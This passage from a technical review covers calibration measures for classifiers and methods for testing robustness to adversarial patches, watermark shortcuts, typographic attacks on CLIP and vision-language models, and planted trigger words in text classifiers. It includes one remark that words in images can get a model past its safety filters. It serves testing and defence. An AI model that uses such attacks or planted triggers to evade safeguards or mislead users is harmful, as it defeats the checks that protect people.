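ECE can also overstate calibration error on small test sets, because chance moves each bin's accuracy away from its confidence and ECE counts every such deviation as error. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 20 predictions at 90% confidence, the gap between confidence and observed accuracy will be about 5 percentage points on average. With 2,000 predictions, it will be about half a point. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier with confidences like those of a real ResNet-110. With 200 predictions and 15 equal-width bins, ECE was systematically large even though the true calibration error was zero.

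The bias can lead a designer to choose the wrong correction. Roelofs and colleagues estimated which of three standard corrections worked best for each of ten trained networks. Choosing by ECE led to that correction for only three networks, while choosing by their own version of ECE led to it for seven. Their version puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin and keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises with confidence. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also favours equally filled bins, because the results then depend less on the number of bins. Hekler and colleagues used 15 such bins for the ImageNet figures given earlier, and their findings held under other versions of ECE and under measures that need no bins.

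ECE also looks only at the predicted class. If a classifier gives "banana" 60%, it makes no difference to ECE whether the other 40% goes to "toaster" or "mug". It does matter to a doctor whose second most likely diagnosis is a dangerous disease. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, therefore proposed a class-wise version, the static calibration error:

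SCE = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_b (n_bk / N) × |acc(b, k) − conf(b, k)|.

For each of the K classes, SCE bins the predicted probabilities of that class for all N inputs, and acc(b, k) is the fraction of inputs in bin b that belong to class k. The adaptive calibration error, or ACE, instead uses R bins per class that hold equal numbers of predictions, so it averages the K × R gaps between accuracy and confidence with equal weight. In a 1,000-class problem, most of the probabilities are close to zero and can dominate the average, so Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out those below a threshold such as 0.01.

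In one of their ImageNet tests, replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out data reduced ECE from 0.067 to 0.015. A version of ECE that kept the classes separate fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. Some of that remaining error may be small-sample bias, since each class has far fewer predictions to fill its bins, but the correction clearly helped individual classes less than one would expect from the overall ECE.

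### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues asked what a calibration measure ought to estimate in the first place. They propose the smallest average change that would turn the predictions f into perfectly calibrated predictions g:

distance(f) = min_g average |f(x) − g(x)|.

In the example with two inputs, the distance is at most 0.001, because moving both probabilities back to 50% restores calibration. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that a small change to a predictor cannot cause a large jump in this measure.

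*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that calculating the distance exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large problem. The distance also depends on which inputs received which predictions, so a list of predictions and outcomes is not enough to determine it. Błasiok and colleagues therefore look for measures that approximate it. One is the smooth calibration error, the largest value that the average of w(f) × (y − f) can reach. Here f is the predicted probability, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and w can be any function that stays between −1 and 1 and has a slope no steeper than 1. The best w is positive where events happen more often than predicted and negative where they happen less often. The slope limit forces w to give similar weights to similar predictions, such as 49.9% and 50.1%. The smooth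 calibration error is always within a factor of two of the smallest distance that the predictions and outcomes allow. For practical use, Błasiok and colleagues recommend two other approximations. Interval calibration adds a penalty for wide bins to the binned ECE. Laplace kernel calibration multiplies the errors of every pair of predictions and gives more weight to pairs with similar probabilities.

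A related measure is easier to plot. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) replaces the bins with a weighted average at every confidence level that gives nearby predictions more weight than distant ones. It then averages the size of the smoothed gap between outcomes and predictions. The method sets the width of the neighbourhood from the data, so the user has nothing to tune. Błasiok and Nakkiran also provide a free Python package, relplot, that draws the matching reliability diagram.

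With ordinary bins, adding the bin width to the ECE gives an upper limit on the distance if sampling error is negligible. Fifteen equal bins add 0.067, so an ECE of 0.02 guarantees only that the distance is below about 0.087. The theory covers events with two outcomes, so for a classifier with many classes, the event is usually whether the predicted label is right.

A classifier can have a small distance from calibration and still lead to bad decisions. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) makes this point in general terms. Suppose bananas and toasters are equally common, and a classifier gives every toaster a 51% probability of being a banana and every banana 49%. Changing each probability by one percentage point would make the classifier calibrated, yet anyone who picks the more probable label will be wrong every time.

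*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error by fitting a correction to the confidences on one part of the data and measuring how much it improves the predictions on the rest. No fitted correction can beat the best possible one, so on average the improvement never exceeds the true calibration error. The method can also split the error into overconfidence and underconfidence, which helps show whether stickers make a classifier overconfident.

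### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss judge the whole set of predicted probabilities, one input at a time, without bins. If p_k is the probability given to class k, and y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, then

Brier score = Σ_k (p_k − y_k)²

log loss = −log p_true,

where p_true is the probability given to the true class. Both are averaged over the test set, and lower is better. For the invented banana photograph in the first section, the Brier score is 0.007 without the sticker and 1.93 with it, close to the maximum of 2. Log loss rises from 0.07 to 4.02. It has no maximum, so a few inputs whose true class receives almost no probability can dominate the average.

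Both are proper scores, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a forecaster reports q. The expected squared error is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21,

which is lowest when q = 0.7. ECE offers no such incentive. A classifier that ignores its inputs and always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero.

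The 0.21 in this example remains even when the forecaster is exactly right, because the event itself is uncertain. The same split applies to a whole test set. Let f be the confidence, let Y be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let C be the accuracy among all predictions with confidence f. Then

average (f − Y)² = average (f − C)² + average C(1 − C).

The left side is a Brier score for confidence alone. The first term on the right measures miscalibration. The second, called refinement, is small when the classifier separates predictions that are almost surely right from those that are almost surely wrong.

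A better Brier score can therefore come from better calibration, better refinement or both. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the Brier score as a measure of total calibration. The score does cover every class, but it also includes refinement, so "total calibration" is an overstatement. The Brier score and ECE can even move in opposite directions. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) reports a correction that improved the overall Brier score and log loss but worsened overall ECE.

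### Whether confidence ranks the errors

A person who checks the least confident predictions needs the errors to be among them. AUROC for errors (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means that every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence separates them no better than chance.

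Eight of the ten predictions in the table are right and two are wrong, which makes 16 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. All eight right answers have higher confidence than the error at 0.55, but only one has higher confidence than the error at 0.97. AUROC is therefore 9/16, or 0.56. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so squaring them all would leave it unchanged but make a calibrated classifier underconfident.

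The risk–coverage curve shows what the ranking is worth in practice. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the classifier gives an answer, starting with the most confident, and risk is the error rate among those answers. For the ten predictions, risk is 20% at full coverage. Withholding the least confident answer removes the error at 0.55 and lowers the risk to 11%. Withholding more then makes matters worse, because the error at 0.97 remains while correct answers disappear. At 50% coverage the risk is back to 20%, and at 20% coverage it is 50%. A sticker that produces a confident error has the same effect. (A classifier that may return several labels at once needs other measures.)

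### Entropy and mutual information

Predictive entropy measures how widely a classifier spreads its probability over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k.

Predictive entropy is meant to capture total uncertainty about the label, including uncertainty about classes other than the predicted one. With natural logarithms, it is 0 when one class has all the probability and log K when all K classes have equal probability.

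Mutual information requires several sets of predictions for the same input, for example from networks trained separately. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose two networks each assign 50% to banana and 50% to toaster. The entropy of the average prediction is 0.69. Each network's own entropy is also 0.69, so mutual information is zero. If one network assigns 100% to banana and the other assigns 100% to toaster, the average prediction is still 50% each, but each network's own entropy is zero, so mutual information is 0.69.

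In the first case, the photograph may be ambiguous, and more training might not help. In the second, the networks have learned different rules, perhaps because they had too few similar examples. Mutual information is meant to capture this second kind of uncertainty, but it measures only disagreement among the particular networks used, and networks trained on the same photographs can make the same mistake.

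Neither entropy nor mutual information reliably detects a local anomaly. In the banana example, entropy falls from 0.27 without the sticker to 0.09 with it, because the classifier assigns higher confidence to the wrong answer. If the sticker affects every network in the same way, mutual information will also be close to zero. Both measures should therefore be tested in the same way as confidence, by checking whether they correctly rank the errors on anomalous inputs.

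### A thousand inputs and an ECE of zero

Suppose a classifier gives 90% confidence to each of 1,000 inputs. It correctly classifies 893 of the 950 clean inputs (94%) and 7 of the 50 anomalous ones (14%). Its overall accuracy is therefore 90%, so its ECE is zero with any choice of bins, and its smooth ECE and distance from calibration are also zero.

On the anomalous inputs, however, the classifier's confidence is 76 percentage points too high. At 90% confidence, a calibrated classifier would get 45 of these 50 inputs right, but this one gets 38 fewer. On the clean inputs, it gets 38 more right than its confidence implies. The two differences cancel only because anomalies make up 5% of the test set. At 1%, overall ECE would be 0.032 and the classifier would look slightly underconfident. At 10%, ECE would be 0.04 and it would look slightly overconfident.

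A second classifier might assign the same labels, but with 94% confidence on the clean inputs and 14% on the anomalous ones. The table compares the two classifiers using the right-or-wrong version of the Brier score.

| Measure | 90% confidence on everything | 94% on clean, 14% on anomalous |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Overall ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| AUROC for errors | 0.50 | 0.71 |
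| Risk at 95% coverage | 10% | 6% |
| Anomalous inputs wrong with at least 80% confidence | 86% | 0% |

The difference of 0.030 between the Brier scores comes entirely from refinement. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls this part of the score the grouping loss. It arises when predictions with the same confidence have different chances of being right. The paper's example is a calibrated test that gives a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer, although everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of another does.

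The full grouping loss depends on the true probability for every input, which nobody knows. Perez-Lebel and colleagues instead estimate a lower bound by dividing inputs of similar confidence into regions and comparing the accuracy in each. They found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, notably under dataset shift. These results concern calibration and do not show how the networks respond to stickers, but the method could still help when nobody has marked which inputs are anomalous. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes a corresponding diagram that splits every bin into two groups, chosen to make their accuracies as different as possible.

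### What to report

An evaluation should report accuracy, average confidence, a calibration error, the Brier score and log loss separately for clean and anomalous inputs. Average confidence minus accuracy should keep its sign, because confidence needs to fall when the difference is +76 points and rise when it is −4 points. Separate figures for clean and anomalous inputs can reveal trade-offs. Roschewitz and colleagues found that methods that improved calibration under dataset shift often worsened it on ordinary images. If an anomaly can appear in many positions, an average over them may hide a bad one, so the evaluation should also report the largest drop in confidence at any position.

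The evaluation should report AUROC and the risk–coverage curve for clean and anomalous inputs together, as well as for each group separately. The second classifier in the table gives the same confidence to every input within a group, so its AUROC is 0.5 on each group. It usefully gives anomalous inputs less confidence than clean ones, but only the combined AUROC of 0.71 reflects this. Combined figures depend on the share of anomalous inputs, so the evaluation should state that share and, if possible, repeat the calculation for the share expected in use.

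The most direct measure of dangerous failures is the share of all anomalous inputs that the classifier gets wrong at high confidence. "High" should mean above the threshold at which the system acts without a person's approval, and the designer should fix that threshold before the test. If the share were calculated only among errors, additional low-confidence mistakes would lower it and make the classifier look better.

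This share is uncertain when the test has few anomalous inputs. For the first classifier, 43 confident errors out of 50 give a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 93%. Even if a test finds no confident errors in 50 independent inputs, the true rate could still be about 6%. Lane recommends estimating this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new test sets at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the measure each time. If the test places stickers at many positions on the same photograph, each draw should include the photograph with all its stickered versions, because they provide much less information than the same number of different photographs.

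## Testing a classifier with pasted, hidden and misleading details

Ordinary photograph collections contain too few stickers, watermarks and half-hidden objects for testers to report separate figures for clean and anomalous inputs, so they usually paste, print or cover details themselves. Their choices can greatly affect the results. In one set of experiments described below, the same sticker changed the same network's answer for 19% of pictures when placed at a random position and for 79% when placed at the worst position.

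### The order of a test

The tester starts by listing the anomalies expected in use. For a classifier of hospital scans, these include scanner marks, rulers and typed labels. The classifier needs a test with printed toaster stickers only if somebody could gain from fooling it.

The next step is to paste each anomaly at several sizes and on a grid of positions. Moving a 32-pixel square across a 224-pixel picture 16 pixels at a time gives 13 × 13 = 169 positions, and moving it two pixels at a time gives 9,409. The coarser grid is usually enough for a first look.

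The tester also pastes a neutral patch of the same size at every position, such as a plain grey square or the same sticker with its pixels shuffled. Any pasted patch hides part of the picture, and the neutral patch shows how many of the errors come from that alone. Suppose a sticker changes 30% of the answers that were right without it, and a grey square in the same places changes 22%. Then only about eight percentage points are due to what is printed on the sticker. This classifier mainly needs to handle hidden parts better, and capping the influence of each region would help little.

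At each position, the tester records the predicted label, its confidence and the probability of the true class. The last two are easy to confuse. If the probability of the true class falls from 90% to 20%, the classifier may be 75% confident in "toaster", or it may have spread the remaining probability over dozens of classes. Only the "toaster" prediction would get past a rule that refers low-confidence predictions to a person.

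If someone could plausibly attack the classifier, the test ends with an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the classifier's defence.

The neutral patch matters most when the tester reports the worst position for each picture. Suppose a grey square has a 1% chance of changing the classifier's answer at any one position, and the tester tries 100 positions. If the positions were independent, the chance that at least one changes the answer would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Neighbouring positions are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a harmless square can still look dangerous if the tester tries enough positions.

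### Ready-made patches

Making an adversarial patch for a particular network takes a lot of computing, so many testers reuse existing patches. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) published ten, each 50 pixels square and meant to make a network predict one class, such as "plate", "banana" or "electric guitar". They designed the patches to work on three older convolutional networks at once, then pasted each one, randomly shifted and rotated, into 5,000 ImageNet pictures and tested 127 networks on the resulting 50,000 images.

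The table gives results for four of these networks. The last column is the share of pictures the network assigned to the class the patch was made to produce.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Patch's intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (used to make the patches) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% |

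Adversarial training means training a network on inputs altered to make it fail, in this case by small changes to the whole picture. The three adversarially trained networks that Pintor and colleagues examined in detail almost never predicted the class a patch was meant to produce, yet their accuracy still fell by 13 to 16 percentage points. A tester who counted only predictions of the intended class would have thought them nearly immune. A patch can also move the intended class up the rankings without making it the top prediction. GoogLeNet ranked the intended class first in 9.0% of pictures but placed it in the top five in 32.6%.

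Pintor and colleagues used random patches as a control. A network's accuracy on clean images predicted its accuracy with random patches quite well, but predicted its accuracy with the optimised patches less reliably.

### PatchMap and the worst position

Shifting patches randomly does not show how harmful the worst position is. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, set out to measure this with PatchMap, a collection of an ordinary ResNet-50's predictions for images with patches at closely spaced positions. They took the ten ImageNet-Patch patches at three sizes and moved them two pixels at a time across ImageNet validation images, without rotating them. They counted an attack as successful if the network gave any wrong label to an image it had classified correctly without the patch.

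The paper gives worst-position results for two of the ten patches. The table shows the share of pictures whose label changed for at least one patch position, and the average drop in the true class's probability at the position where that probability fell most.

| Patch size in pixels | Share of picture | Label changed, "plate" | Label changed, "guitar" | Drop, "plate" | Drop, "guitar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
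| 50 × 50 | 5.0% | 84% | 94% | 62 points | 71 points |
| 25 × 25 | 1.2% | 79% | 82% | 60 points | 62 points |
| 10 × 10 | 0.2% | 69% | 71% | 45 points | 48 points |

The smallest patch covers 100 of the picture's 50,176 pixels, which is 0.2%, not the roughly 2% given in the paper's text.

Kimhi and colleagues report that a patch covering one five-hundredth of a picture can change seven answers in ten, but each of their figures is a maximum over thousands of positions, and they report no results for a neutral patch. At a random position, the 25-pixel "plate" patch changed only 19% of the same network's correct answers, compared with 79% at the worst position. Some of the difference must come from pictures where two classes were nearly tied and almost any small square in the right place would have changed the answer. Without a neutral patch for comparison, it is impossible to say how many such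 pictures there were. The 10-pixel results are the most doubtful, because shrinking a 50-pixel pattern to a fifth of its width destroys much of its detail.

The number of pictures behind these results is also unclear. Kimhi and colleagues report running 110 million placements, but the design they describe would require about 19 billion. They mention leaving out positions where the patch would cross the picture's edge, but that would remove at most about two-fifths of the placements. At roughly 10,000 positions per combination of picture, patch and size, 110 million runs would cover only about 11,000 of the 1.5 million combinations.

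The confidence figures show that the true class lost a lot of probability, but not how much of it went to a single wrong class. The paper says PatchMap can measure changes in ECE and the Brier score, but gives no figures for either. The published results are therefore evidence about robustness, and only indirectly about calibration.

Kimhi and colleagues also propose measuring the share of pictures that a patch fools at more than a given fraction of positions, which is less extreme than considering only the worst position. A patch that works at one position in 10,000 is a problem if an attacker can choose the spot exactly, while one that works at half of them is a problem even without precise placement. At full size, the "plate" patch depended less on position than the "guitar" patch, though the "guitar" patch did better over its best 40% or so of positions.

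The paper gives results for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with patches at random, fixed and "guided" positions, but not at the worst position. Guided patches went where separate image-labelling software most confidently found an object. The table shows how often each patch changed a correct answer.

| Patch | Ordinary, random | Ordinary, guided | Adversarially trained, random | Adversarially trained, guided |
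|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, 50 × 50 | 39% | 46% | 36% | 39% |
| Guitar, 50 × 50 | 32% | 36% | 24% | 30% |
| Keyboard, 50 × 50 | 33% | 37% | 21% | 26% |
| Plate, 25 × 25 | 19% | 21% | 11% | 14% |
| Guitar, 25 × 25 | 19% | 22% | 9% | 12% |
| Keyboard, 25 × 25 | 18% | 20% | 10% | 12% |

Adversarial training reduced the success rate by 3 to 12 points. The benefit is smaller than it looks, because each network is scored only on pictures it gets right without a patch, and the adversarially trained one gets fewer right. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained by the same method had a clean accuracy of 53.5%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 usually reaches about 76%. Combining these figures with the first row suggests that with a large "plate" patch at a random position, the ordinary network would be right about 46% of the time and the adversarially trained one about 34%. This is a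 rough estimate across two studies, but it shows why a tester should report accuracy on all pictures alongside any success rate.

The advantage of guided placement is also smaller than claimed. The paper reports an average advantage of 8 points over random placement for the four ordinary networks, but its table for the large "plate" patch shows only 6 or 7 for each. A guided patch also covers more of the object, so even a grey square in the same place would probably do more damage than one placed at random.

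### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

A classifier is robust if no pattern within the stated limits fools it, but a failed attack shows only that the patterns tested don't work. Accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. If a network keeps 83% accuracy against ready-made patches but only 30% against patches made for it, its worst-case accuracy is 30% or less.

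*The Unseen Adversaries* tried the ten ImageNet-Patch patches on ten classifiers. The accuracy of ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, fell only from 85.1% to 82.7%, and the patches produced their intended class in 0.7% of pictures. All three networks used to make the patches were convolutional, so this result mainly measures how well the patches carry over to a different design. Patterns fitted to the transformers themselves succeeded far more often in the tests by Gu and colleagues and by Cools and colleagues described earlier. Those tests used different conditions, but the gap is far too big to take the 0.7% as a measure of safety.

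Slight changes in conditions can make even a ready-made patch more effective. When *The Unseen Adversaries* added impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels very bright or very dark, the patches' success rate rose from 7.0% to 30.3% against a ResNet-50 and from 0.7% to 5.7% against ViT-B/16. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 12.5%. The comparison doesn't include noise without a patch, so the noise alone may have caused some of the lost accuracy. Noise alone is much less likely to explain why the models assigned the patch's intended class to so many more pictures.

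Pintor and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing their collection as a quick preliminary check and recommending a direct attack on the target model for a more accurate result. A direct attack is enough for testing an undefended network, but a defended one needs an adaptive attack, because the defence may stop the usual attack for reasons an attacker could get around.

A defence might find patches by their garish colours and blank them out. Ready-made patches are garish, so it removes them and accuracy looks excellent, but an attacker who knows about the detector will look for a pattern that it lets through. Other defences round off or randomise some step inside the network. Most attacks improve a patch by following the slope of the network's scores, and such a step can leave them no useful slope to follow. The attack then fails, but the classifier is as vulnerable as before because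 harmful patterns still exist.

A few checks help reveal an attack that has failed in this way. Larger patches should succeed at least as often as smaller ones, and a longer search at least as often as a shorter one. A directed search should beat random guessing. A patch that covers nearly the whole picture should succeed almost every time, since hardly any evidence for the right answer remains. If a check fails, the attack is probably at fault, and its result should not count as evidence that the classifier is robust.

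The attack should also target the failure that matters in use. If the system sends every prediction below 80% confidence to a person, the test should search for wrong labels with confidence above 80%. Some attackers may want to change only the confidence, to flood the human reviewers with cases. The report should state what the attacker knew, which patch sizes and positions the test allowed, and how long the search ran. Even a strong adaptive attack can miss a patch that fools the classifier, so only a proof can rule out every such patch.

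### Watermarks

Tests for stray features differ because the tester is looking for something the classifier has already learned. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found a clue in ImageNet's "carton" class. Many of its training pictures carry a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or of someone who works there. None of the carton pictures in the validation set have this watermark, and a ResNet-50 classified only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% over all classes.

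To find out whether the watermark was responsible, Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W by stamping a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times, on the middle of every validation picture. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on real cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the networks in the main comparison, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points and accuracy on cartons rose by an average of 26.7. Even the least affected network lost 3.1 points.

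The rise on cartons is the clearest evidence that the networks had learned to associate the watermark with cartons. But ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" across all the watermarked pictures increased by only 7.56 points, which seems too little to account for the overall 26.7-point fall in accuracy. The overlay also disturbs the centre of the picture, where the object usually is, and Bykov and colleagues found that Chinese characters affect many classes besides "carton". Testing an equally transparent overlay of meaningless strokes would help separate these effects.

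More training data did not remove the shortcut. CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, classifies a picture by finding the class description that fits it best. Although CLIP had never been trained on ImageNet's labels, its accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16 points with the watermark. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of hundreds of millions of web pictures used to train some CLIP models.

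These tests cover only the stray features their designers thought of. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that passing one does not show that a model uses meaningful features, and that removing one shortcut can lead the model to rely on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) similarly points out that real data contain several shortcuts, and that any set of edits that change a suspected shortcut but not the true label covers only some of them.

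Testers should therefore vary the known stray features separately and together. Li and colleagues built a second dataset, UrbanCars, to do this. Each picture shows a car against a background, with another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, to its right. The classifier must label the car as an urban or country type. In training, the background and the extra object each match the car's type 95% of the time, so both mismatch in only 0.25% of pictures. The test measures how much accuracy falls when only the background mismatches, when only the object does, and when both do. In a single combined score, less reliance on the background could hide more reliance on the extra object.

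### Written words

A more general weakness of CLIP and related models is that they can classify an image by the text in it. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, Goh and colleagues discovered in 2021 that CLIP would classify an object as whatever was handwritten on a label attached to it. Later work traced the effect to particular attention steps in the last layers, which pass information about the text into the summary CLIP uses to classify the image.

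*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-controlled test. The researchers collected 1,162 photographs of an object with an unrelated English word on a sticky note beside it, such as a clock with a note reading "taxi". For the control, they painted over the word in the colour of the note. Each model had to choose between the object and the written word. Across 99 models of the CLIP type, the word reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The note covered the same part of the background in both versions, so the hidden background cannot explain the difference.

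Some models did worse than chance. ViT-L-14-336, one of OpenAI's original CLIP models, correctly classified 99.2% of the photographs with blank notes but only 33.9% of those with words, choosing the word about two times in three. Training data made a large difference. A slightly smaller model, ViT-L-14, scored 40.1% when trained by OpenAI and 74.7% when trained on a different dataset.

Westerhoff and colleagues also tested larger models that give text answers to questions about pictures. The table shows some of them, including three versions of LLaVA, which all use the ViT-L-14-336 model above to process the picture.

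| Model | Blank note | Written word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The largest LLaVA did much better than the smaller ones with the same image component, so a larger language model can apparently make up for some of the image component's weakness. But a larger model isn't always better, since Gemma 3 did worse with 12 billion parameters than with 4 billion. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may score differently, but *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) still finds that irrelevant text misleads CLIP models and the larger systems built on them. *Dyslexify* (2025) also lists studies in which written words did more than cause wrong labels,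 getting a model past its safety filters or diverting it from its task.

Testers can use digital text in place of handwriting, although it overstates the number of failures. Westerhoff and colleagues digitally added the same words to the blank notes in a standard typeface and concluded that synthetic attacks closely match real ones. For the CLIP-type models with good accuracy on blank notes, handwriting caused failures on an average of 359 photographs and typed words on 495, with 341 in common. Typed words therefore found about 95% of the failures caused by handwriting.

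Models trained without text may be less easily misled by words in an image. *SwordBench* (2026) stamps class names such as "church" over photographs and hypothesizes that DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone, does not learn to treat such text as a hint. The ImageNet-W study gives reason for caution, because it found that a ResNet-50 trained only on pictures and class labels had learned to associate Chinese writing with cartons without being able to read it.

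### Trigger words

A trigger word is the text equivalent of a sticker on an image. It is a word or short phrase that changes a text classifier's answer without changing what the text means for the task. A classifier can learn a trigger by accident. For example, if most training reviews that mention a certain actor are favourable, it may learn to treat the actor's name as a sign of praise. An attacker can also plant a trigger by adding training examples in which a rare string always has the same label. A planted trigger barely affects accuracy on clean text, because the string almost never appears there.

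The test follows the same steps as with pictures. For the actor's name, a tester could take 1,000 unfavourable reviews that the classifier labels correctly, insert the name in a harmless phrase at several positions, and use an unfamiliar name as a control. If the actor's name changes 180 labels and the unfamiliar name changes 30 (both numbers are invented), about 150 of the changes are due to what the classifier has learned about the actor. Someone must also check that the edited reviews keep their original meaning.

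A planted trigger is much harder to find, since the tester doesn't know which string to try. Deleting one word at a time and watching the classifier's confidence can reveal a trigger, but only if a text in the test set contains it.

### Hidden regions

To test how a classifier handles hidden parts, the tester covers more and more of the object and compares confidence with accuracy at each stage. Suppose accuracy is 95% with nothing hidden and 70% with two-fifths of the object covered, while average confidence falls from 96% to 88%. Confidence has fallen by less than accuracy, so the classifier's overconfidence has grown from one percentage point to 18.

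The covering is itself an anomaly, and its colour and texture can affect the result, as they did for the half-visible cat in the experiments of Rosenfeld and colleagues. A tester should try several fillings, such as grey, the picture's average colour and a blurred copy of the covered area, and should distrust any conclusion that depends on a particular filling.

Evidence on confidence under occlusion is scarce. *CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) offers some for vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text, though it tests counting rather than classification. Each picture shows objects in a regular pattern, such as bread rolls on a tray, with a black box over some of them. The model must give the total, assuming the pattern continues behind the box. The error for each picture is the difference between the true and predicted counts divided by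 their sum. For example, when GPT-4o counted 16 rolls on a tray of 20, its error was 4/36, or 11.1%.

On 924 real photographs, the average error of four models rose from 21.1% without the box to 27.4% with it. GPT-4o's error rose least, from 13.3% to 14.8%, and Qwen2-VL's rose most, from 19.0% to 29.3%. On a sample of 100 photographs with the box, people had an error of 3.8% and the models 26.8%. Much of the models' error came from difficulty with counting itself. For three of the models, a list of the visible objects' coordinates reduced the average error with the box from 25.7% to 17.3%. Filling in the hidden area with an image generator reduced it only to 23.2% and slightly increased GPT-4o's error.

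Pothiraj and colleagues conclude that models can be overconfident when objects are hidden, but their evidence comes only from Qwen2-VL. They measured its confidence by asking the model for it, and by generating 20 answers and taking the share of the most common one. With both measures, lower confidence tended to go with larger errors, but the model was sometimes confident and far off. Their curves also compare confidence with the average size of the counting error rather than with accuracy, and a model that is always off by one could have a small average error and never be right. The result gives a reason to test classifiers for overconfidence under occlusion, but it doesn't show how overconfident they are.

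### Finding the region that decided an answer

A tester can use an occlusion map to find which part of a picture caused a confident mistake. To make the map, the tester slides a grey square over the picture, runs the classifier at each position, and colours the map according to how far the score of the predicted class drops.

In the invented banana example, covering the sticker lowers the toaster logit from 8 to 1 and the toaster probability from 98.2% to 4.7%, so the sticker stands out clearly on the map with a drop of more than 93 percentage points. Covering the banana instead lowers the banana logit and makes "toaster" slightly more probable.

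Mapping the drop in confidence would fail with two stickers. If each adds seven to the toaster logit, the logit is 15 and the confidence is 99.998%. Covering either sticker leaves a logit of 8 and a confidence of 98.2%, a drop of less than two points, so neither seems to matter. Mapping the logit solves this problem because the logit still drops by seven. But if a classifier uses only the highest toaster score anywhere in the picture, covering one of two identical stickers doesn't change the logit either. The tester then has to cover regions in pairs, and 169 positions make 14,196 pairs.

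An occlusion map also depends on the size of the square and what fills it. A small square may cover only part of a sticker, and a large one may cover the sticker and half the banana. PatchMap is similar to an occlusion map but uses an adversarial patch instead of the grey square, and its maps are similarly patchy. In the examples shown, most positions with the largest effect were on the object, but much of the object was not especially sensitive.

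Attribution maps are much quicker, because they need only one or a few passes through the network instead of hundreds. They divide a class's score among the pixels. A simple version measures how steeply the score changes when a pixel changes slightly, then multiplies this slope by the pixel's value. This gives each pixel's exact contribution if the score is a plain weighted sum, but only an approximation in a deep network, because the slope can be very different once a pixel has changed a lot.

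A cap on regional evidence illustrates this limit. In the earlier example, the cap cut the sticker's contribution from −15 to −4.6. Small changes to the sticker leave the contribution at −4.6, so the slope is zero and the attribution map is blank over the region that contributed most. An occlusion map would show the full 4.6. Some attribution methods avoid the zero slope by adding up the slopes along a path from a reference picture, often a black one, to the real picture. With a black reference, however, these methods assign no contribution to a black object, because it looks the same as the reference.

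Attribution maps are most useful when compared across many pictures. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that an earlier study used SpRAy, a method that groups similar attribution maps, to discover that VGG16 relied on a watermark when it predicted "carton". Carton pictures often also have a web address or a date in the bottom right-hand corner. The network probably did not learn these, because the usual preprocessing crops the edges. A tester who draws maps on uncropped pictures could easily attribute a prediction to a detail that the classifier never receives.

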